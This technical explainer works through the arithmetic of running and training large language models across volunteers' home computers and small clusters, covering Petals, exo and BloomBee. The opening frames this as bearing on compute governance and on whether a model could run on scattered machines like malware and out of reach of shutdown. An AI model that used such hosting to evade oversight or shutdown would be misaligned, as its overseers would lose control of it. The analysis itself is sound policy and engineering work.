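# Running and training large AI models across many scattered, weak machines

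## What does a large model need from the machines it runs on?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies normally run them in data centres, on racks of specialised processors (GPUs) joined by short, very fast cables. A few projects instead run or train one model on many separate computers connected only by the ordinary internet. In one of them, Petals, volunteers each host a slice of a model. These projects bear on whether a large model could run on thousands of scattered ordinary machines, as malware does, or needs servers that somebody can find and switch off.

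The question has become practical because much of AI regulation assumes that large models need large data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a frontier-scale data centre uses so much power and land that regulators can track it through the electricity grid and satellite images. Newer training methods may let a developer spread the same work over sites too small to notice. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of about a hundred papers, raises a similar concern: many monitoring proposals work only while training over the internet stays far behind the frontier. Rahman considers a rich developer with server-grade chips, not someone with a collection of home PCs. But anyone can now download the weights of some very large models,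 so someone who only wants to run one could skip the training.

### How a model produces a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Inside each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's list on its own. After the last layer, the software computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, picks one of the likely ones, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress that this loop is sequential in *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, a survey of running models outside big data centres. In the loop's basic form, each new token has to wait until the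 one before it has gone through every layer.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers in its layers. They stay the same for every user and prompt. Activations are the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and they are far smaller than the weights. In Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each list has 7,168 entries, according to the model card, *Kimi K2 Base*. At two bytes per entry, the list for one token takes about 14 KB.

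Attention also needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token in every layer, a "key" and a "value". Recomputing them at each step would make the work grow with the square of the text's length, so the software stores them in a KV cache, one for each conversation. The cache grows in proportion to the conversation's length. A model with 70 billion parameters typically has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes a number, that is about 330 KB per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills 33 GB. The cache also ties a conversation to particular machines, because if one drops out, its part of the cache is lost.

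Inference, the use of a trained model to produce output, has two phases, each limited by different hardware. In the first (prefill), the model processes the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. In the second (decoding), the model produces one token per pass, and the processor spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

### How much memory the weights take

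The memory needed to store a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each one, divided by eight. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits takes 140 GB, more than the 80 GB on one of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. Quantization reduces this by storing each number with fewer bits. At 4 bits the same model takes 35 GB, and a model with a trillion parameters takes 500 GB. This loses some accuracy, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Real files are slightly larger than the formula gives because they also store scaling factors for small groups of weights.

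Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is an example of a current model at this size. It has 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones, according to the developer's documentation (Mistral, 2026). *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, on 29 October 2026. The weights take 2.1 TB at 16 bits and about 525 GB at 4 bits. Even at 4 bits, they fill six H100s and most of a seventh, not counting the memory needed for conversations.

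Moonshot's Kimi K2 also has about a trillion parameters, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured its download at 958.52 GB. That is close to one byte, or 8 bits, per parameter, so a 4-bit version would take a little under half a terabyte. Some open-weight models are larger. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a later Moonshot model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

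The gap between 1.05 trillion total and 52 billion active parameters comes from a design called mixture-of-experts. The feed-forward step of a layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer. Its router picks 8, and one extra block runs for every token. According to the published dimensions, each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, that makes 1.01 trillion, practically the whole model. The nine blocks that run in each layer add up to about 24 billion parameters across the model, which is most of the 32 billion listed as activated on the model card.

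A machine can't store only the experts it needs, because the router chooses again for every token in every layer. If the choices were even and independent, about 12% of Kimi K2's 23,000 experts would still be unused after 100 tokens, and probably none after 500. Real routers pick some experts more often than others, so a conversation on one subject may leave some unused for longer, but the software can't predict which ones. Different nodes (a node is one participant in the network, whether a home PC or a server with eight GPUs) can hold different experts, as in some research systems, but the pool as a whole must still hold all of them.

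The design does save computing and memory traffic. For each token, Mistral Large 4 uses only its 52 billion active parameters, or 26 GB at 4 bits each. The main memory of an ordinary desktop delivers roughly 50 GB per second, so reading those parameters takes about half a second per token. Dividing the layers among several such desktops doesn't shorten this time, because the layers still run one after another.

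### What training adds

Training takes much more computing and memory than inference, because it has to change the weights rather than only read them. The software runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the real next tokens, and then works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each parameter that would have reduced the error. Epoch AI estimates that the backward pass takes twice as much computing as the forward pass. The activations from the forward pass have to stay in memory until the backward pass has used them.

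An optimizer then turns gradients into updates. Adam, the usual choice for years, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Storing the weight, the gradient and both averages at 32 bits each takes 16 bytes per parameter. Training a 70-billion-parameter model this way needs about 1.1 TB of memory, compared with 35 GB to run it at 4 bits. Training Mistral Large 4 would need nearly 17 TB. Developers reduce this with lower precision and optimizers that store less. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2 with Muon, which keeps only one average per parameter. Developers can't simply train at 4 bits, though, because most updates are far smaller than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values and would be lost to rounding.

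Training also requires processing a large volume of text. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its v3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. No single machine could process that much text in a useful time, so developers train many copies of the model on different text and keep them synchronized. The simplest method is to exchange gradients after every batch. Epoch AI calculated how long this would take over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each update would involve sending 671 billion 32-bit numbers and receiving the same amount, which takes about 8 days. The run needs about 235,000 updates, so it would last some 5,000 years. By the same calculation, if one exchange may take at most ten minutes, the largest trainable model has about 600 million parameters.

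The 5,000 years are for the naive method, which nobody proposes to use. Low-communication training, in which the copies work alone for many steps between exchanges, cuts the traffic by a factor of a hundred or more. Because the naive method would take so long, nobody could train a large model over the internet until such methods existed.

### Latency and bandwidth

Two properties of a connection matter here. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however small the message. Bandwidth is the amount of data that the connection carries per second. The time to send something is the sum of two terms:

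time = latency + (size of the message ÷ bandwidth)

Connection speeds are measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a 57 Mb/s link carries about 7 MB per second.

Rahman quotes Ookla's Speedtest averages for April 2026 of 310 Mb/s down and 57 Mb/s up in the United States, and 207 down and 47 up in China. The upload speed matters more, because one home machine can receive data from another only as fast as the other uploads it. Speeds also vary widely, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a range of 20 to 500 Mb/s for home contributors in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*. Links inside a modern data centre carry 400 Gb/s or more, about 7,000 times the average American upload speed.

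The table applies the second term of the formula to four kinds of message. It leaves out latency and bases the activation sizes on Kimi K2's dimensions.

| What the machine sends | Size | Home upload (57 Mb/s) | Data-centre link (400 Gb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for one token | 14 KB | 2 ms | 0.0003 ms |
| Activations for a 2,000-token prompt | 29 MB | 4 s | 0.6 ms |
| Gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model, 32 bits | 280 GB | 11 hours | 6 s |
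| Weights of Mistral Large 4, 4 bits | 525 GB | 20 hours | 10 s |

Latency on the internet is typically tens of milliseconds, though Rahman assumes 100 ms as a deliberately harsh case. Inside a data centre it is microseconds. When one home machine sends another the activations for a single token, transmission takes 2 ms, far less than the latency, so a faster connection would barely help. For a long prompt, and far more for gradients, transmission takes longer than the latency, so bandwidth matters more. Bandwidth can be bought, but distance sets a minimum latency. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a message over 6,000 km needs at least 30 ms each way.

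Chen, Yang and colleagues compared data-centre and internet links while building BloomBee, a system for running models across the internet. They split a model of 30 billion parameters over three machines, each with a high-end gaming GPU, and processed 32 requests at a time. At each step, a machine sent 416 KB of activations to the next, or 13 KB per request. In a data centre with 45 Gb/s links, the network transfer took 10 ms, or 18% of the total time. With the machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, on links of 331 and 76.5 Mb/s, it took 58 ms, or 57% of the total. This sixfold gap understates the difference between the networks, because the payload itself needs less than 0.1 ms at 45 Gb/s, so nearly all of the 10 ms must be overhead unrelated to bandwidth. Both internet links were also faster than the average American upload speed.

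### Three ways to divide the work

*Pipeline parallelism* splits a model by layers. Each node holds a few consecutive layers and passes their activations to the next node. Most systems that work over the internet use this method because only neighbouring nodes need to exchange data, and only once per pass. A node needs memory only for its own layers and their part of the KV cache. But a single conversation keeps only one node busy at a time, and every hand-off adds latency to every token. With ten hand-offs at 100 ms each, latency alone adds a second per token.

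*Tensor parallelism* splits the work inside each layer. Every node computes part of the same step, and then all of them must add up their partial results before any can continue. Unlike pipeline parallelism, this shortens the computing time for a single token. But the usual scheme needs two such exchanges per layer, so a 61-layer model like Kimi K2 needs 122 per token. At 100 ms each, the exchanges alone take about 12 seconds. BloomBee therefore uses tensor parallelism only among GPUs in the same machine.

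*Data parallelism* gives each node a full copy of the model and different data. This is easy for inference, since copies serving different users don't need to communicate. In training, the copies must combine their updates, which is the traffic in Epoch AI's 5,000-year calculation. Each copy also needs memory for the full weights, gradients and optimizer state, which for a sizeable model is far more than an ordinary PC has. Combining methods gets around this limit. In some of Rahman's simulated runs, each small group of nodes holds one copy as a pipeline, and many such groups train in parallel. The model can then be too large for any single node, but nodes must send activations over the internet within each group as well as updates between groups.

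## How does Petals run one model across many people's computers?

Petals is free software that splits a language model by layers across volunteers' computers. Engineers from Yandex, Hugging Face and several universities built it within BigScience, the open research project that produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) presented the first version. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) added Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and explained the algorithms in more detail. Both papers are old for this field, but few similar systems are documented as fully, and researchers still use Petals as a test bed.

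### The path of one request

Petals has two roles. A server is a computer with a GPU that holds several consecutive layers, and it may well be somebody's gaming PC. A client is the program on the machine of the person who wants an answer. One computer can play both roles. A request then goes as follows:

1. The client cuts the text into tokens and looks up each token's list of numbers in an embedding table, which it stores itself. This table is less than 3% of BLOOM's weights.
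2. The client finds a chain of servers that together hold every layer and opens a session with each of them.
3. It sends the lists for the whole prompt to the first server. That server runs its layers, fills its KV cache and passes the activations to the next server, which does the same.
4. The activations from the last server go back to the client, which turns them into the next token.
5. The client embeds the new token and sends it down the same chain. From here on, each message carries the activations of a single token, because the servers already hold the rest of the conversation in their caches.

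In the first version of Petals, each server returned its output to the client, which forwarded it to the next server. Version 2.0.0 let servers send outputs directly to each other in 2023, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The client still receives a copy of every server's output so that it can rebuild the cache of a server that goes offline.

The servers that hold the model's first layers can reconstruct the user's text from the numbers they receive, so the developers advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust.

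Borzunov and colleagues asked for a GPU with at least 8 GB of memory, 16 GB of main memory and a 100 Mb/s connection on each server, and recommended 25 Mb/s for clients. These hardware requirements were modest even in 2022, but 100 Mb/s is nearly twice the average American upload speed.

### How servers choose their layers

Each Petals server uses a distributed hash table, a lookup table split among the participants, to announce which layers it holds. No central coordinator assigns the layers. Before joining, a server measures how many tokens per second its GPU can process and how many its connection can carry, and publishes the lower number as its throughput.

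For each layer of the model, a new server adds up the throughput of all the servers that already hold it. It then picks the stretch of consecutive layers with the lowest totals. Suppose a model has eight layers with totals of 30, 30, 10, 10, 20, 20, 40 and 40 tokens per second. A server with room for three layers will take layers 3 to 5, whose totals of 10, 10 and 20 are the lowest of any three consecutive layers. It strengthens the weakest layers because every request must pass through every layer, so the network can't process tokens faster than the layer with the lowest total. The layers have to be consecutive because each gap would add another transfer of activations between servers.

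Servers repeat the comparison from time to time because other servers join and leave. Before switching layers, a server simulates how the others would rearrange themselves in response, and it switches only if total throughput would then be at least 20% higher. With a lower threshold, servers would switch too often, and each switch wipes the caches of the conversations that run through the layers the server was running.

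Borzunov and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with 206 servers, each with room for one to ten of BLOOM's 70 layers. The number of servers online rose and fell daily between 15 and 110. When servers picked their layers at random, the network had zero throughput most of the time because at least one layer was missing. With the full rule, throughput stayed within 10–15% of that of the best possible arrangement for most of the run. The simulation used no GPUs or real network, so it tested the assignment rule but not the system's speed.

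### How the client picks a route

The client needs a chain of servers that covers every layer in order. It treats this as a shortest-path problem, where the length of each step between servers is the network delay plus the time the server needs to compute its layers, in milliseconds. The client measures delays by pinging the servers and reads their computing speed from the hash table. It updates this information in the background, so it doesn't have to start over when a server leaves.

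In early versions, clients could end up with a slow chain of servers, especially when many servers were far away, according to the release notes for version 2.0.0 on Ecosyste.ms. The new version added the delays between servers to the map and checked whether a server had enough free memory for the KV cache of another conversation. Once the client has chosen a chain, it uses it for the whole conversation.

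In the developers' own tests, Petals' rule for choosing layers reached 90–100% of the best possible total throughput. But a person waiting for an answer cares about the time per token, which Sun, He and colleagues (2025) optimized for in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*. They proved that finding the best combination of layers and routes is NP-hard, so no known method can solve large cases exactly in reasonable time. Their approximate method sets aside memory for the expected conversations before it gives a server any layers, places layers on the fastest servers first, and then routes each request along the shortest path. In controlled experiments and simulations, it cut inference time by 60–80% compared with Petals' own rules. Nobody has shown the same gain on a public network of volunteers, but the result suggests that the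 same machines could run faster than Petals' published speeds.

### The time for one token

For one token, the activations visit the stages of the chain one after another, where a stage is one server and its layers. The time per token is therefore a plain sum:

time per token = sum over all stages of (compute time + network delay + payload ÷ bandwidth)

The compute time of a stage is the number of its layers times the time per layer. The last two terms are the previous section's formula for sending a message. Sun and colleagues use the same sum, but merge the two network terms and add a separate, larger term for the prompt. They checked it against Petals running BLOOM on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. The time grew linearly with the number of layers, as the formula predicts. Extra conversations on the same server barely slowed the others as long as all their caches fitted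 in its memory.

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 GB at 4 bits, so six machines with 6 GB to spare can hold it as a chain of six stages. Each machine holds about 13 layers, or a little under 6 GB of weights. A mid-range gaming card that reads memory at 400 GB per second needs about 15 ms to go through them. A one-way network delay of 33 ms is a fair guess for machines on the same continent. Each hop carries a list of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, or 16 KB, which takes 2 ms to send at 57 Mb/s. That makes 50 ms per stage and 300 ms per token, or about 3.3 tokens per second. Returning the result from the last server to the client adds another 35 ms, which lowers the speed to about 3 tokens per second.

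The model needs at least six machines, because its weights alone fill 35 of their 36 GB. The layers don't divide evenly and the KV cache needs room too, so a real chain would have at least seven stages. Seven stages would generate about 2.6 tokens per second, counting the trip back to the client. If the client had to forward every message, as in the first version of Petals, each stage would need two trips instead of one, and six stages would generate about 2 tokens per second.

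Delay accounts for two thirds of the 50 ms per stage, and transmission for only 2 ms. Doubling everyone's bandwidth would save 1 ms per stage, while using machines in the same city, with a delay of 5 ms, would save 28 ms. Borzunov and colleagues' measurements of Llama 2 on three servers fit this. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s left the speed at 2.29 tokens per second, but raising the round-trip delay from under 5 ms to 100 ms lowered it to 1.57. That raised the time per token from 437 to 637 ms. The extra 200 ms is what four one-way trips of 50 ms would take (one to the first server, two between servers and one back).

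The same measurement shows that the estimate of 15 ms for computing is optimistic. The three servers had Nvidia T4s, which are slow data-centre GPUs with 16 GB of memory, and they took 437 ms per token with almost no network delay. That is 5.5 ms per layer, about five times the figure in the example. At that speed, the six-stage chain would produce only 1.5 tokens per second. On machines without a usable GPU, reading the weights from main memory would take 0.7 seconds per token in total, and the chain would produce about one token per second.

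The formula also shows why Petals tries to keep chains short. Each extra stage adds a network trip without reducing the total computation. Splitting the model helps because every layer can stay in fast memory, so the best chain has as few stages as the machines' memory allows.

### Long prompts

With a long prompt, bandwidth matters more than delay. For 10,000 tokens, which is about the length of a long report, the payload is

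10,000 tokens × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes = 164 MB

and at 57 Mb/s this takes 23 seconds for each hop. The KV cache for such a prompt takes about 3.3 GB, so it wouldn't fit in the six-machine chain at all. With seven machines there are seven hops before the last server can start, and if each server waits for the whole prompt before passing anything on, the transfers take 161 seconds. Software could reduce this by sending the prompt in pieces, so that one server is already uploading the first piece while it receives the second. The hops would then overlap and the total would come closer to 23 seconds, plus the time for computing.

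Two features of Petals change the figure in opposite directions. It compresses activations to 8 bits before sending them, which halves the payload with no noticeable loss of quality, Borzunov and colleagues report. But each server also sends a copy of its output to the client for recovery. The copy adds almost no load for a single token, but for a long prompt it doubles the load on the upload connection, which roughly cancels the saving from compression.

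The same paper gives indirect evidence for the effect of bandwidth. The developers timed passes over 64 texts of 128 tokens at once, which load the network much as a long prompt does. With BLOOM on twelve servers, going from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s slowed these passes from 180 to 66 tokens per second, while token-by-token generation stayed at 1.24 tokens per second.

Once the chain has processed the prompt, the caches hold it, so the user's computer only needs to send the new tokens for the next message in the conversation. A chat with short messages therefore suits this kind of network much better than a program that feeds the model a new document every time.

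### What the papers measured

The first experiments used BLOOM, which takes 352 GB at 16 bits per weight and would need 44 servers with 8 GB GPUs. Borzunov and colleagues stored the weights at 8 bits, which cut the number of servers to 22 and halved the network delay, with almost no change in the model's scores on three standard tests.

They then ran BLOOM in three settings. The first had three servers with an A100 each. The second had twelve "virtual" servers, made by dividing those same A100s to imitate weaker machines. The third was a real network of 14 servers in Europe and North America, with a mix of gaming and workstation GPUs, some in university labs and some privately owned. Their connections ran at 100 to 1,000 Mb/s, and four of them were behind firewalls. The 2023 paper added the Llama 2 test on three T4s, with 4-bit weights. All the speeds in this table are for one user generating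 one token at a time, on sequences of 128 tokens.

| Model and machines | Bandwidth | Round-trip delay | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 3 servers with an A100 | 1 Gb/s | under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| BLOOM, 3 servers with an A100 | 100 Mb/s | 100 ms | 1.23 |
| BLOOM, 12 virtual servers | 100 Mb/s | under 5 ms | 1.24 |
| BLOOM, 12 virtual servers | 100 Mb/s | 100 ms | 0.57 |
| BLOOM, 14 real servers on two continents | 100–1,000 Mb/s | not controlled | 0.83 |
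| Llama 2 70B, 3 servers with a T4 | 100 Mb/s | under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 70B, 3 servers with a T4 | 100 Mb/s | 100 ms | 1.57 |

The real network is the most informative row because it is the only one with real distances and mixed hardware. It ran at 0.83 tokens per second, or 1.2 seconds per token. If the chain went through all 14 servers, that is 86 ms per stage, in the same range as the worked example. These were fairly good machines, since even the weakest had an 11 GB or 12 GB gaming GPU and every connection was at least 100 Mb/s.

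The first version of Petals slowed only slightly when several people used it at once. With twelve virtual servers and a delay of 100 ms, eight simultaneous clients each lost about 20% of their speed. A server spends most of a single user's session waiting for the next activations to arrive, so it has time to serve others. Sun and colleagues found that servers run out of memory long before they run out of computing power or bandwidth. They estimate that an A100 server on a 100 Mb/s link could compute and send enough for more than 80 conversations with BLOOM, but has room for the caches of only 21, even when the conversations are short.

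Later releases were faster. According to the notes on Ecosyste.ms, the public network in 2023 ran Llama models of 65 to 70 billion parameters at up to 5–6 tokens per second and Falcon 180B at about 2, and 4-bit weights roughly doubled the speed over 8-bit ones. Six tokens per second leaves 167 ms per token for computation and network delay, so by the formula the chain probably had two or three stages, with large GPUs close to each other. Six home PCs with 6 GB each would have to finish each stage in under 30 ms, including the delay.

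### Offloading as the comparison

Both papers compare Petals with offloading. In this method, one person keeps the whole model in the computer's main memory, or on its disk, and copies the layers to the GPU one after another. The GPU holds only a few layers at a time, so the computer has to copy the entire model again for every token. For BLOOM at 8 bits, over the fastest common connection between memory and GPU at the time, the lower limit is

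176 GB ÷ 32 GB per second = 5.5 seconds per token

or 0.18 tokens per second, even with an infinitely fast GPU. From the fastest disks it is 22 seconds. In practice, offloading was slower still. Borzunov and colleagues measured 0.05 tokens per second for BLOOM on an A100 and 0.14 for Llama 2 on a T4.

Offloading is a more useful comparison for Petals than a data centre, because Petals was built for people who have one computer and a model that doesn't fit on its GPU. Without other people's help, they would use offloading. It is also the fairest test of the basic idea, because both methods move data over a link for every token. Offloading moves 176 GB of weights over a fast link inside the computer, whereas Petals moves about 14 KB of compressed activations per hop over a slow network connection. The data-centre figure is useful as a ceiling. Three A100s in a single machine ran BLOOM at 2.46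 tokens per second, and spreading them over separate servers reduced the speed by about 30% even on a fast network. But somebody who could use such a machine would have no reason to join Petals.

How much faster Petals is than offloading depends on which offloading figure is used. The 2023 paper claims up to ten times faster, and Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023), the developers' summary, gives a range of 3 to 25. Compared with the measured offloading speed of 0.05 tokens per second for BLOOM, even three servers with a 100 ms delay are 25 times faster. Compared with offloading's theoretical limit of 0.18, the real network on two continents is only 4.6 times faster. These comparisons use three to fourteen GPUs for Petals and one for offloading. To account for this, the developers had ten people with ten gaming GPUs all use Petals at once. Each got 0.34 tokens per second on a 100 Mb/s connection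 with a 100 ms delay, compared with 0.04 if each had offloaded alone.

Petals has no such lead over offloading on large batches. Offloading can copy the weights once and use them for 64 texts, which spreads the copying time over all of them. At that batch size, the theoretical best for offloading was 170 tokens per second, and the real Petals network reached 179.

For smaller models, a single machine has also become a stronger alternative. At 4 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model fits in the main memory of a desktop with 64 GB, and the processor can run it at about 1.4 tokens per second without a GPU or a network. The six-machine chain would be about twice as fast under good conditions, but slightly slower than the desktop if its machines had no GPUs. Spreading a model over the internet is mainly useful when the model is too large for the main memory of any one machine available.

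### The public network in 2026

Anyone can set up a private Petals network, and the developers also ran a public one open to anybody with a suitable GPU. An early outside user, Willison (2023, *2nd January 2023*), ran BLOOM through the public network from a free online notebook after an 8 GB download.

Petals appears to be dormant as of 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to 7 September 2024, and a later copy of its record shows no changes in the preceding year, although people were still downloading the package about 500 times a month. The *petals* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed it as inactive in May 2026. The project's description still lists Llama 3.1 with up to 405 billion parameters, Mixtral 8x22B, Falcon and BLOOM, all released in 2024 or before.

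A model on this list is available only when each part of it is on at least one server, according to *Public Petals Swarm*, a guide from Kalavai, a company that connected its users to the network. The guide still described the public network as open to new servers in April 2025. It is uncertain whether enough volunteers remain to keep any large model complete, and a single missing layer would stop it from running. Before Petals could run newer models with a different design, such as the trillion-parameter ones, somebody would have to write the code to support them.

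## How far can local networks and better scheduling raise the speed?

The chain of six home machines in the last section produced about three tokens per second, and network delay took up two thirds of the time. Some developers put the machines next to each other, which almost eliminates the delay. Others leave them far apart and try to get more work done for each trip across the internet.

### Machines in one home or office

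exo is free software from the company EXO Labs that joins the computers in one home or office to run a model that none of them could hold alone. The machines only need enough memory between them. An older version of EXO Labs' instructions gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which takes 16 GB and could run on two MacBook Airs with 8 GB each, or on a Mac Mini and two Raspberry Pi boards.

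When exo starts, it finds the other devices on the network and measures each one's computing speed, memory size and memory bandwidth, and the links between them. It then decides how to split the model among them. According to exo's older instructions, adding a weak device slows each reply but raises the group's total output.

exo can split a model by layers, as Petals does, or use tensor parallelism. With the 122 exchanges per token that tensor parallelism needs for Kimi K2, the delay of the link decides whether the method is usable at all:

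| Connection | Delay per exchange | Delay per token (122 exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet, harsh case | 100 ms | 12 s |
| Internet, same city | 5 ms | 0.6 s |
| Thunderbolt cable, ordinary networking | 0.3 ms | 37 ms |
| Thunderbolt 5 cable with RDMA | 0.05 ms | 6 ms |

The last two delays come from *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025). RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets one computer read another's memory without passing the data through several layers of network software. Apple added it for Macs with Thunderbolt 5 ports in late 2025, and exo 1.0 supported it from the start. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports that Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens per second over an ordinary connection and 25 with RDMA. The difference is 160 ms per token, or 1.3 ms per exchange if both runs used tensor parallelism, so an exchange over an ordinary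 connection probably takes much longer than the 0.3 ms in the table.

Geerling tested exo on four Mac Studios that Apple had lent him. They had 1.5 TB of memory between them and cost nearly $40,000. Qwen3 235B, a Chinese model with 235 billion parameters, ran at 32 tokens per second on all four. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives the figures from his charts for two larger models, in tokens per second:

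| Model | 1 Mac | 2 Macs | 4 Macs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion parameters | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | too large | 21.6 | 28.3 |

Four machines ran DeepSeek 1.5 times as fast as one. These models fell well short of the speedups EXO Labs claims, up to 1.8 times on two devices and 3.2 times on four, but they ran faster with each Mac that Geerling added. With llama.cpp, a popular program that splits models by layers, adding machines generally slowed the models down.

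These speeds depend on expensive machines as well as short cables. One of the Macs reads its memory at 819 GB per second, about 16 times as fast as an ordinary desktop. The method also doesn't extend to many machines. There was no switch for Thunderbolt 5, so Geerling had to connect every Mac to every other one, and he hadn't seen a cluster of more than four. He was using prerelease software and sometimes had to reboot the whole cluster.

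Apple now advertises linked Mac Studios, claiming that four of its newer ones run AI models up to three times as fast as one, according to a German report of August 2026, *Thunderbolt 5 verbindet mehrere Mac Studios zu einem Super-Rechner*. In October 2026, *Apple und Meta machen gemeinsame Sache* described Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, about 42 billion of them active, running on two Mac Studios. Apple reports over 36 tokens per second on four, presumably for the same model. This setup uses Apple's MLX software instead of exo.

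### One machine for the prompt, another for the answer

Reading a prompt depends on arithmetic speed and writing the answer on memory bandwidth, so in October 2025 EXO Labs joined two machines with opposite strengths. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, does about 100 trillion operations per second but reads its memory at only 273 GB per second. The Mac Studio manages 26 trillion operations and 819 GB per second. EXO Labs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* reports the times for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 32:

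| Machines | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 1.47 s | 2.87 s | 4.34 s |
| Mac Studio | 5.57 s | 0.85 s | 6.42 s |
| Both | 1.47 s | 0.85 s | 2.32 s |

The pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone and 1.9 times as fast as the Spark alone. The "4x" in the title is closer to the gain in the prompt phase. The gain over the Mac shrinks as answers get longer, because the Mac generates them with or without the Spark. At the same speeds, the pair would be only 1.3 times as fast as the Mac for a 500-token answer.

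For this to work, the Spark has to send the KV cache to the Mac. exo sends it one layer at a time while the Spark works on the next layer. At 8 bits per number, the cache for this prompt takes about 0.5 GB, which the 10 Gb/s cable between the machines carries in 0.4 seconds, well within the time the Spark needs to process the prompt. A home connection uploading at 57 Mb/s would need 75 seconds, which is too slow for machines in different homes to divide the work this way.

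Others may not be able to reproduce the result yet. According to a build guide on longform.social, the public version of exo uses only the CPU on Linux, the Spark's operating system, so the Spark's GPU goes unused.

### Micro-batching

When machines are far apart, a GPU in a chain sits idle while its activations travel to the next GPU. BloomBee, a system Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, fills some of this time with micro-batching. It divides a batch of 32 conversations into two groups of 16. After the GPU finishes the first group, it copies the result to main memory and starts on the second group while the CPU sends the first. In steady operation, a stage then takes as long as the slower of computing and sending, instead of the sum of both. This saves at most half the time, when computing and sending take equally long.

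Micro-batching helps more as the connection gets slower. With a 30-billion-parameter model on three RTX 5090s, high-end gaming GPUs, it raised output by 5% at 250 Mb/s, 18% at 125 Mb/s and 40% at 20 Mb/s. At 500 Mb/s and above it gave no gain, and BloomBee turned it off. On a fast 45 Gb/s network, it cut the output of two other models by 18–19%, because a GPU takes almost as long to process half a batch as a whole one.

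### Compressing the activations

Chen and colleagues chose a lossless method because they worried that rounding activations to 8 bits, as Petals does, would reduce accuracy. Each activation is a 16-bit number whose first byte holds the sign, the rough magnitude and the two most significant digits. Many activations have similar magnitudes, so the first bytes repeat a lot, while the second bytes look almost random. BloomBee therefore compresses the first and second bytes separately. For a 13-billion-parameter model, this shrank the activations to 46% of their size. ZSTD, a standard compression program, shrank them to 69% without the separation. Compression took 0.3 seconds for data that needed 28 seconds to send at 20 Mb/s.

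In the main test, with the 30-billion-parameter model, the saving was smaller. The data per hop fell by a quarter, from 416 to 313 KB. Compression alone raised the output by 18% at 20 Mb/s, and compression with micro-batching raised it by 76%.

The comparison with Petals probably overstates BloomBee's advantage. Petals sent 416 KB per hop, which is exactly the size of 32 lists of 6,656 numbers at 16 bits, so it must have run without its 8-bit compression. That compression would have halved the data, a saving twice as large as BloomBee's with this model.

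### Guessing several tokens per trip

Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model, called the draft model, to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass and keeps them up to the first one it rejects. If it keeps three tokens on average, it needs only a third as many passes. This saves computing time in a data centre, and over the internet it also saves network trips. However, each trip has to carry the activations for every guess, including those the large model rejects.

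Chen and colleagues worked out when the exchange pays. Speculation speeds up generation only if the bandwidth is higher than

S* = B · (N − a) · D ÷ [(a − 1) · t_net + (a − m) · t_comp − c ÷ n]

where

- B is the number of conversations in the batch,
- N is the number of guesses sent per conversation, and a the average number of tokens gained per pass,
- D is the size of the activations for one token,
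- t_net is the network delay per transfer, and t_comp the computing time per stage for an ordinary pass,
- m is how many times longer a stage takes to check the guesses than to compute one token,
- c is the time the draft model needs for its guesses, and n the number of stages.

The numerator is the useless extra data, and the denominator is the time saved at each stage.

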